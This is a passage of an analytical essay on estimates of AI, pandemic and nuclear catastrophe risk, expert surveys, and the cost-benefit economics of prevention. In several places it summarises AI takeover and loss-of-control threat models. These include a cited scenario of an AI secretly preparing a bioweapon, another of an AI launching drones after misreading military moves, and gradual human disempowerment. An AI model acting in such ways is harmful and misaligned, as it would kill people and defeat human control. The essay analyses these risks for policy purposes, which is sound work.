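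People estimating the later steps may also forget what the earlier ones imply. By Carlsmith's fifth step, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage that companies and governments failed to prevent, which is a reason to doubt that they would stop what comes next. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a small group of people using AI to seize power.

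Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can also give an estimate that is too high. Someone who avoids extreme numbers may write 10% for a step whose real chance is 1%, and two such steps make the product a hundred times too high. Leaving out a step at which the disaster could have stopped has the same effect as giving that step a probability of 100%.

Carlsmith asked reviewers of his argument for their own estimates. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, gave more than 77%. Thorstad, the critic of high estimates for biological risk, gave 0.00002%, which is lower by a factor of almost four million.

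### Four surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In its general question, the group asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The group ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026.

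The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details of the fourth survey. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3%. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

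The doubling of the median probably exaggerates how far opinion moved. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the median only just reached 10%, with 51% of the pooled answers at or above that figure. The mean rose much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports from the survey's data that the mean was 16.2% in 2023, when the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys, so a different mix of people may account for part of the change.

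The wording also affected the answers. In 2023 each respondent saw one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for both the general version and one limited to the next 100 years. The third version asked only about disasters that happen because people can't control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The general version already includes those disasters, so the median for the narrower one should have been the same or lower. The respondents evidently didn't have a settled probability to report in any format.

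Wording made a bigger difference to the forecasts of AI progress. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. The slight difference between the two events is hard to accept as the only explanation for a 56-year gap.

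Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* against the common suspicion that people who worry about AI are more likely to take part. Her invitations described the subject only as the future of AI progress, she paid participants, and in 2023 about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. People who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

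That is good evidence against the suspicion, since people with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken part in order to sound an alarm. But if people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same answer as people who have studied it, the answer may come more from a habit of saying "5%" for something unlikely than from analysis. Karger's experiment with answer formats suggested that the public has this habit, and AI researchers may share it.

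Even so, the surveys show that some AI researchers are worried, regardless of who failed to reply. In 2024 about 760 publishing AI researchers, 4% of all those invited, put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. Grace argues that this kind of result disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. She recommends treating the answers as rough estimates that need closer analysis before anyone acts on them.

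The fourth survey's researchers caution that their sample doesn't represent the AI industry and probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences that supplied the names. They also warn that even experts may judge an unprecedented danger badly. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A researcher can have a different main concern and still give a 10% chance of disaster, but the result suggests that this estimate plays a small part in how most researchers think about AI.

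### Slow and rapid progress

The AI Impacts question has no deadline and doesn't require anyone to die, which makes it awkward to use in a calculation about deaths this decade. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer source from the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids both problems. It presents the ninth survey of a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

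It asked about two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

| AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 are close to the 2.13% and 12% that superforecasters and experts gave in the 2022 tournament. A 10% risk by 2100, spread evenly, would be about 1.4% a decade. But if the risk between 2030 and 2050 is spread evenly over those years, the experts' forecasts imply a risk over the next ten years of about 2% if AI improves rapidly and 0.3% if it improves slowly. Shulman and Thornley's conversion of Ord's 10% a century gives 1.05% a decade, which lies between the two. Whether their constant rate is too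 high or too low for the coming decade therefore depends mostly on how fast AI improves.

A single estimate of the risk by 2100 requires a probability for each future. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives average probabilities from an earlier round of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. If the risk in the remaining futures, where progress is moderate, is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. This calculation is crude because it combines average probabilities with median risks from a later survey. One reader has also argued that the institute misreported the answers used to calculate those averages.

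The experts who gave reasons agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first. The panel does expect such accidents, with the median expert giving a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster giving 70%.

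In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 18 of 24 AI risks as more than 10% likely to become catastrophic by 2030. They could give such high ratings because the threshold for catastrophe was again low, and a loss of $100 billion was enough to meet it.

In the rapid future, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. Some panellists thought AI would be so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others regarded war and disease as large risks in their own right. Overlap between risks complicates Shulman and Thornley's method of combining separate estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war. If a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, the total will be too high if analysts count the deaths under both AI and pandemics, and too low if those estimating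 each risk assume the other estimate includes them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and notes that the panel tries to address some of them by questioning the same people repeatedly. Repeated questioning can show whether individuals change their minds, but it doesn't correct for which experts agreed to join.

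### Who gives the answers

The median answer to roughly the same question was 10% among AI researchers, 25% among leaders in AI safety, and around 50% among the audience at a talk about the danger.

The 25% comes from a survey that the organisers of a small summit for leaders in existential risk gave to attendees in February 2026. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so it covered every cause, though AI was clearly the main one for this group.

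People who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of preventing it, and critics complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for holding similar views. The leaders may be right, since they have probably studied the arguments more closely than the average conference author. But selecting people in these ways would produce a high median estimate whether or not they were right.

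The audience figure comes from a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compare the answers of 89 people before and after the event. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Self-selection and the survey's design may both have raised the answers. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and the middle of the seven answer options was 40–60%. In about an hour, the event raised the estimates of people who knew little about the subject by an average of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

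Reporters also quote estimates from current and former employees of AI companies, for whom selection bias is hardest to judge. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) covers the reaction to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on aligning the company's AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The newspaper's summary changed this to "this decade", which ends in about four years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

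Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. As Smartmania notes, Palisade admits that the interviewees are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, and safety teams are overrepresented.

Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 large language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Answers from newer models varied even less. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements, because the models have probably learned from published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures. This could mean that estimates differ with capability, but price is an imperfect measure of it.

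An analyst who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a 10% estimate is likely to get an answer based on the same polls, with no indication of how much the respondents disagreed.

### Mass death and loss of control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. People could hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take back control. Predicting this takes more evidence than predicting serious harm, because the forecaster must also show that the loss would be permanent.

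A cost-benefit analysis that counts only deaths requires an estimate of how often a loss of control would kill people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that an AI takeover would, in expectation, kill about half the people alive at the time, and that the chance of extinction after a takeover is about 25%. No observations support these numbers, but they illustrate how much the distinction between loss of control and deaths could matter.

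If only half of Ord's 10% AI risk involves at least 5 billion deaths, Shulman and Thornley's total falls from 17% to 12.5% a century, or from 1.85% to about 1.3% a decade. To cut the risk per decade by 0.1 percentage points, their measures would have to remove nearly 8% of it instead of a little over 5%.

The table groups the estimates by outcome. The extinction estimates are individual views, so they deserve less weight than the medians elsewhere in the table.

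| Source | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mass death** | | | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | By 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | The same | By 2100, rapid progress | 10% |
| **Human extinction** | | | |
| Hubinger | Extinction from AI | Within ten years | More than 10% |
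| Irving | Extinction | No period given | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| **Permanent disempowerment** | | | |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | AI systems take power from nearly all of humanity, an existential catastrophe | By 2070 | 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | The same | By 2070 | More than 10% |
| **Extinction or disempowerment** | | | |
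| AI Impacts, 2023 | Either outcome, because of AI | No time limit | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Either outcome, because of AI | No time limit | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Either outcome, from any cause | By 2100 | 25% |
| Kestin and Soares, audience before the talk | Either outcome, because of AI | No time limit, companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

### Whether governments should use these numbers

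Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, recently called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should go by the second remark.

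In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. They find no past event similar enough to an AI takeover to supply a frequency, and no theory that predicts how AI and society will develop as physics predicts an asteroid's path. The third way is expert judgement, which people can trust when the experts have a record of being right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can't build such a record for very rare events.

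The arithmetic supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about these forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a long series of unrelated events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. Even if 1% were right, there would be a 37% chance that none of the first 100 events happened, so 100 non-events are hardly evidence of a mistake. It would take about 300 to bring that chance down to 5%. No forecaster has answered 300 resolved questions about separate catastrophes, and a good record on elections doesn't show that someone can tell 1% from 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the people who forecast AI risk are often those who already worry about it, so their errors probably don't cancel out.

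Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about how harmful it will be. She would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that a probability is a clearer way of saying how likely someone thinks an event is, and that giving one doesn't imply any particular amount of evidence.

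These replies are good arguments against a ban on numerical estimates, but they don't make the estimates more accurate, as Shulman and Thornley need. A government that has to guess could reasonably guess 0.1% instead of 10%. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't justify confidence that the risk is close to zero, because there is no record to support that estimate either.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the existential risk is negligible. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures may pass this test, because the threat of pandemics like COVID-19 could be enough to justify them. Research on AI safety might pass it too, if it also prevents the smaller accidents that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects. The panel's 62% estimate is also a judgement, but it can be checked fairly soon,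 because the median expert thinks that such an accident, if it happens by 2050, is as likely as not to happen by 2035.

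## From a risk over a century to a benefit in dollars

Shulman and Thornley build their 17% century risk from Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Adding the three gives 18%, but a sum counts a world twice if it would suffer two of the catastrophes. They assume instead that the dangers are independent, and multiply the chances of escaping each one:

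combined risk = 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly, that is 1.85% a decade. They expect the world population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill at least 5/9 of the population. If everyone is equally exposed, each American's risk is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. About 6.45% of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which brings the average risk down to roughly 1%.

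They describe this as about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident. At the 41,000 road deaths a year they cite, that risk is about 0.12% a decade, so the ratio is closer to eight times.

### Testing the 1.85%

The assumption of independence matters little, because it can't make the figure of 1.85% a decade wrong by more than a factor of two. The total would be lowest, at 10% a century or 1.05% a decade, if pandemics and nuclear wars happened only in centuries that also had an AI catastrophe. It would be highest, at 18% a century or 1.97% a decade, if no century had more than one kind of catastrophe.

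Double counting has a similarly small effect. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI, describes one scenario in which an AI system secretly prepares a bioweapon and kills between 2 billion and 2.8 billion people, and another in which an AI system misreads Chinese military manoeuvres and launches drones. AI risk can therefore overlap with the risks of both pandemics and war. But even if Ord's 10% for AI already included his entire 3% for pandemics, removing the overlap would only lower the total to 14.5% a century, or about 1.55% a decade.

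Mixing definitions causes larger errors. Ord's 10% for AI includes some futures that people would survive, such as the dystopias that *Extinction of the human species* (2025) counts among existential risks. Shulman and Thornley assume that every full-scale nuclear war kills 5 billion people, based partly on Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation. That estimate is an average, so some wars could kill fewer than 5 billion, and Shulman himself expects a lower toll, though still in the billions.

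If only half of the AI catastrophes and half of the nuclear wars killed 5 billion people, the combined risk would fall to about 10% a century, or 1.1% a decade. The pandemic figure needs an upward correction. If including pandemics from which humanity later recovered doubled it from 3% to 6%, the total would rise to about 13% a century, or 1.4% a decade. These corrections partly cancel out, but nobody has estimated any of them with much care.

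The tournament forecasts are a rough outside check on the 1.85% figure. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses their totals for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, which are 9.04% from superforecasters and 20% from experts. Spread evenly, those are about 1.2% and 2.8% a decade, on either side of 1.85%. But the totals include catastrophes from any cause and with a much lower death toll than the 1.85% covers, so 1.85% is high by the superforecasters' standards.

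Assuming that the risk is constant over time is the weakest part of the conversion. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes the danger of AI from "state risks" such as nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as the world is exposed to them. A constant rate is a reasonable first guess for a state risk, but the danger from AI depends more on when a particular technology arrives.

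If catastrophe would come soon after human-level AI, the AI risk for a decade is the chance that such AI arrives in that decade, multiplied by Ord's 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. With a 5% chance of arrival, the AI risk is 1%, almost exactly what a constant rate gives. With a 30% chance, it is 6%, and the combined risk from all three dangers rises to about 6.8%. AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a 50% chance of machines that could replace people at all work by 2042 or 2098, depending on the wording, and the earlier date would make 5% far too low. So the constant-rate figure for the decade could be several times too low even if Ord's century figure is right, or too high if human-level AI is still decades away.

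### Why uncertainty raises the decade figure slightly

The century figure is also uncertain, and allowing for this raises the estimated risk for the decade. Suppose the century risk is equally likely to be 1% or 33%. The average is 17%, as before.

- If the century risk is 1%, the decade risk is 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or 0.10%.
- If the century risk is 33%, the decade risk is 1 − 0.67^(1/10), or 3.93%.

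The average of the two decade risks is 2.01%, slightly more than the 1.85% from converting 17% directly. They differ because the calculation counts a century as lost after its first catastrophe, so when the risk is high, later decades add less to the century's total and the first decade accounts for more of it.

The effect is small, and it depends on keeping the average at 17%. Replacing the 33% with 10% gives an expected decade risk of 0.57%. Doubting the high estimates is a reason to use a lower number in a way that simply being unsure is not.

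### What the package contains and costs

More than 90% of the spending that Shulman and Thornley propose is for biological threats. It would pay for protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, and better ways to trace a pathogen to its source. The second-largest item is a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would sequence genetic material from waterways and wastewater to detect new pathogens.

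| Part of the package | Basis of the estimate | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness in the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $88.2 billion over five years, then the same again | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory covering the United States | $18.4 billion to set up, $10.4 billion a year to run | $122.4 billion |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A budget of $80 million a year | $0.8 billion |
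| Nuclear measures | Rough ceiling | $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Rough ceiling | $10 billion |
| Total | | $319.6 billion |

The nuclear measures are mostly diplomatic. They include a revived treaty on intermediate-range missiles, more capacity for international inspectors, and a commitment to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. Shulman and Thornley admit that experts disagree about how such measures would affect the risk. The AI money would go to research on how to make powerful systems do what people intend, how these systems work internally, and what rules and institutions should govern their development.

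They round the total up to "less than $400 billion". Even if AI safety cost eight times as much as they allow, the total would still be below $400 billion.

AI accounts for more than half of the 17% risk but gets about 3% of the spending, while biology accounts for about a sixth of the risk and gets 94%. This split may be reasonable, because protective equipment and monitoring networks are expensive and research is comparatively cheap. But it means the cost estimate is mainly for biosecurity, even though most of the baseline risk comes from AI.

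### Pricing 181,500 lives

Economists value reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together save one life in expectation. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $7 million. This is the sum of what they would pay for small reductions in risk, not a price that any of them has put on their own life or someone else's.

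Economists estimate what people will pay to reduce their risk of death by asking them (stated preference) or by observing what they do (revealed preference). For example, people buy smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, such as servicing nuclear reactors or flying new planes. American agencies rely mainly on wage differences, while European agencies tend to ask people. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley start from the bottom of that range.

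Their cut of 0.1pp in the decade's risk then turns into dollars as follows:

- Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1pp, or about 0.055pp.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, $1.27 trillion becomes $646 billion.

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future benefits to compare them with present costs. They discount partly because the money could earn a return elsewhere and partly because people prefer to have good things sooner. Shulman and Thornley apply the rate harshly, assuming that the government pays the whole cost at once and that the entire benefit arrives at the end of the decade. If costs and benefits arrived at the same pace, the discounting would cancel out and the benefit-cost ratio would be about 3.2 instead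 of 1.6.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that a review of studies of protection against ordinary disasters found a median benefit-cost ratio of about 4. A ratio of 1.6 passes a cost-benefit test but is well below that median.

On their less cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of $8.05 trillion and a benefit-cost ratio above 20. They use a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a 0.5pp cut in risk, which they consider a better estimate than 0.1pp. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by five, the higher VSL by about 1.7 and the lower discount rate by about 1.5. With the same official VSL and discount rate but a cut of 0.1pp, the ratio would be about 4.

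### The American rules since 2021

Both official inputs have changed since Shulman and Thornley chose their values. The Department of Transportation, which adjusts its VSL for changes in prices and incomes, raised it to $13.2 million for 2023 and has probably raised it again since.

Federal agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions on cost-benefit analysis. Under the 2003 version, agencies were to use both 3% and 7%. A revision in November 2023 replaced these with a main rate of 2%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, restoring the 3% and 7% rates that Shulman and Thornley use.

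The table gives the value of a 0.1pp cut in risk that arrives at the end of the decade, for each combination of these inputs.

| VSL | Discounted at 7% | At 3% | At 2% (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million (bottom of the 2021 range) | $646 billion | $945 billion | $1.04 trillion |
| $11.8 million (main figure for 2021) | $1.09 trillion | $1.59 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| $13.2 million (main figure for 2023) | $1.22 trillion | $1.78 trillion | $1.97 trillion |

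Every figure is above $400 billion, and the largest is only about three times the smallest, so the choice of discounting rules is unlikely to decide whether this package passes.

That is true only because the period is short. In the lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh points out that discounting at 5% a year would make Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people now alive. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* values human survival over 1.6 million years, and in its model any discount rate above 0.0001% a year can produce the nonsensical result that saving lives has a negative value. Shulman and Thornley avoid these problems by stopping after ten years. They also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already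 alive in 2025, so the present generation's share of the benefit is about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

Changing the unit of value makes a bigger difference. Health economists often price a year of healthy life instead of a whole life. At $100,000 a year, the same 0.1pp cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than $400 billion. At $50,000, a figure American researchers have cited since the 1990s, it is worth about $206 billion and the package fails. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation or rising incomes. They believe many of the individual measures would still pass. Their reply is fair, but at $50,000 the whole package would need a larger cut in risk than 0.1pp.

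*The Loss of Control Playbook* values each death at $50,000, so 2 billion deaths amount to a loss of $100 trillion. At that value, 181,500 lives would be worth about $9 billion. A worldwide figure should be lower than an American one, since poorer people can pay less to reduce their risks. But the American figure of $7 million is 140 times $50,000, while American output per person is only about seven times the world average.

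### Benefits outside the calculation

The $646 billion leaves out some potentially large benefits. Cutting the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1pp saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide, but the calculation includes fewer than 1 in 25 of them. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration already counted harm to foreigners when pricing carbon emissions. They also suggest that countries could share the cost. A measure that cut the risk by 0.1pp for $1 trillion would be too expensive for the United States on their cautious figures, but could be a bargain for a group of countries.

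The calculation also leaves out the benefit of preventing smaller disasters. For pandemics, that benefit alone may cover the cost of the biological measures, which is about $30 billion a year. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the annual risk of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. That is only slightly more than the measures cost, but Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million.

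### Whether a price for small risks fits a catastrophe

A VSL comes from people who face small, separate risks. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects his family to live on in a functioning country if he dies. In a global catastrophe, most of the people he knows would die with him. Economists might reasonably doubt that a price based on workplace risks like his applies to such a catastrophe.

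Part of the doubt is about the size of the figures. Valued at $7 million each, the American deaths in one global catastrophe would come to about $1.3 quadrillion, more than forty years of American output. Nobody could pay that, so the figure is hard to interpret as willingness to pay. Leigh says more generally in the Australian Treasury lecture that the standard tools of economics suit marginal changes, and that economists are less comfortable with unlikely events of enormous scale.

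But Shulman and Thornley only need to price a 0.1pp cut in the probability of the catastrophe, not the whole catastrophe, and for each American that cut is a small change. It lowers their risk of death by 0.055pp over ten years, or about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is smaller than the 1 in 10,000 that researchers often ask about. At a VSL of $7 million, this reduction is worth $385 a year to each person. Most people can easily afford that, though they may not be willing to pay it.

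The reply would not hold for a much more effective package. By the same multiplication, removing the whole 1.85% risk would be worth about $71,000 to each American before discounting, or $23.5 trillion in total, which is most of a year's national output. People who had already given up that much money would value the rest more and offer less for the next cut in risk, so the price per life should fall as the package grows.

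Deaths that happen together are harder to value. A steeplejack's wages show how much money he will accept for a risk to his own life. They can't show what he would pay to prevent a catastrophe that would also kill everyone he knows and end his town and profession, because no job pays a bonus for that risk. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses hypothetical dangers from physics experiments, concludes that people generally underestimate the true costs of extinction. If he is right, a normal VSL is too low for such catastrophes.

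Shulman and Thornley also think the VSL is too low, for a simpler reason. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, because dying of cancer is usually more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley suggest doing the same for deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. The analogy is plausible, but they don't say how much higher the VSL should be, and their figures don't include the adjustment.

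Some people, however, might pay less to survive a catastrophe than to survive a car crash, because survivors of a catastrophe would live in a ruined world. This is a good objection to using an ordinary VSL for food stockpiles or shelters, which save people after the disaster has happened. It is a much weaker objection to using one for prevention, because the people saved go on living in an undamaged world.

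Analysts may also count the same life twice if they add up what everyone will pay for their own safety and then add what everyone will pay for the safety of their relatives. Neither sum would include losses such as the collapse of institutions. So there is a case for adding something to the VSL for a catastrophe, but not for simply adding everything people will pay for one another's safety.

The objections don't produce a better number than $7 million, which on balance still seems a cautious figure for a small cut in the risk but a poor guide to the value of a large one. Leigh describes a check that uses a model of people's overall welfare as well as the VSL. The economist Charles Jones found that spending more than 8% of national income each year to reduce existential risk from AI was justified on his baseline assumptions, even with no weight on future generations. In some of his other calculations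 the figure was 1%. Shulman and Thornley's whole package costs $40 billion a year, a little over 0.1% of American output. But Jones's results depend on how well the spending works, so they don't show that this package is worth buying.

### The same approach in Australia

*Mapping Australia's Risk Landscape*, a 2025 preprint by Jessica Graham and colleagues, makes similar estimates for Australia. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, it puts the loss from the risk of pandemics at about US$4.45 billion and from the risk of nuclear war at about US$3.58 billion. These are probably yearly averages. *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) cites the preprint for the claim that the annual expected harm from global catastrophes may exceed that from conventional hazards "by orders of magnitude". Matt Boyd co-wrote both publications,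 so they are not independent.

For comparison with ordinary disasters, Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group, estimates that an average year brings 4.3 deaths from cyclones, 7.5 from bushfires, 16 from floods and 20 from heatwaves. At $7 million each, those 48 deaths would cost about $330 million. The two catastrophes together come to about 24 times as much. Counting the property that fires and floods destroy would narrow the gap, but the catastrophes would still account for more deaths if Graham and colleagues' figures were ten times too high.

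The preprint's nuclear figure is low by Shulman and Thornley's standards. Ord's 5% risk of nuclear war per century is about 0.05% a year. If such a war killed 5/9 of Australia's 27 million people, the average toll would be about 7,700 deaths a year, or $54 billion at $7 million per life. That is fifteen times the preprint's figure. The preprint may use a lower probability or a lower value per life, but the $54 billion also assumes that Australians are as exposed as everyone else. This is a poor assumption, because Australia grows more food than usual in some simulations of nuclear winter. The same assumption may understate the toll for the United States, which would be a likely target.

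The benefit of a measure is only the part of the expected loss that it would prevent. Australia can't do much to stop a war between other countries, so its government can't save most of the $3.58 billion. For New Zealand, which is in a similar position, Boyd and Wilson therefore recommend measures that would help after a catastrophe anywhere in the world, such as local fuel production, varied crops and backup communications. The value of those measures depends on how many people they would keep alive once trade had stopped, which is a separate quantity from the probability of the war.

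## How low the risk can be before the measures stop paying

The calculation that turns a cut in risk into dollars also works backwards. An analyst can ask how small the cut could be before the benefit only just equals the cost. At that point

reduction × share killed × population × VSL ÷ (1 + *r*)^*T* = cost

where *r* is the discount rate and *T* is the number of years before the benefit arrives. Rearranging gives the break-even reduction, the smallest absolute cut in risk at which a measure pays for itself:

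break-even reduction = cost × (1 + *r*)^*T* ÷ (share killed × population × VSL)

Shulman and Thornley don't publish this figure or the other thresholds derived from it here, but their paper gives the inputs needed to calculate them. Their cautious assumptions are that the government pays $400 billion at once, the benefit arrives ten years later, the discount rate is 7%, and a catastrophe kills 5/9 of 330 million Americans, whose lives are valued at $7 million each. At that discount rate, the cost is equivalent to $787 billion ten years later, and the lives lost are valued at $1.28 quadrillion. Dividing the first by the second gives a break-even reduction of 0.061pp over the decade, or about 1 chance in 1,600. The break-even reduction falls to 0.025pp, or about 1 in 4,000, with the Department of Transportation's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate (the "central inputs" from here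 on).

Their estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points can therefore be 1.6 times too high on the cautious inputs, or 4 times too high on the central ones, before the package fails the cost-benefit test.

Neither threshold mentions the baseline risk. It comes in through the relative reduction, the fraction of the risk that the package removes:

break-even baseline = break-even reduction ÷ relative reduction

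The table gives the lowest risk per decade at which the whole package still pays, with the equivalent risk per century in brackets.

| Fraction of the risk removed | Cautious inputs | Central inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.1% (47%) | 2.5% (22%) |
| 5% | 1.2% (12%) | 0.50% (4.9%) |
| 10% | 0.61% (6.0%) | 0.25% (2.5%) |
| 25% | 0.25% (2.4%) | 0.10% (1.0%) |
| 50% | 0.12% (1.2%) | 0.05% (0.5%) |

If the package removes a tenth of the risk, the "low value" that the risk has to exceed is between 2.5% and 6% a century. That is well below Shulman and Thornley's 17%, but it isn't tiny. The package would still pay if their baseline of 1.85% a decade were three times too high on the cautious inputs, or seven times too high on the central ones. It would not pay if the baseline were ten times too high, and Ord offered the figures behind it only as the right order of magnitude.

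The margin is thinner if the package removes only about a twentieth of the risk, as Shulman and Thornley's own figures imply. On the cautious inputs, it then breaks even at a baseline risk of about 1.1% a decade. The combined risk falls to about that level if only half of Ord's AI catastrophes and half of his full-scale nuclear wars would kill 5 billion people, in which case the package would roughly break even.

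A 1% chance of nuclear war this century, the minimum that Shulman and Thornley defend most firmly, is also too low to justify the whole package on its own. That is about 0.1% a decade, and on the cautious inputs the package would have to remove three-fifths of it to pay for itself.

### Break-even analysis in government

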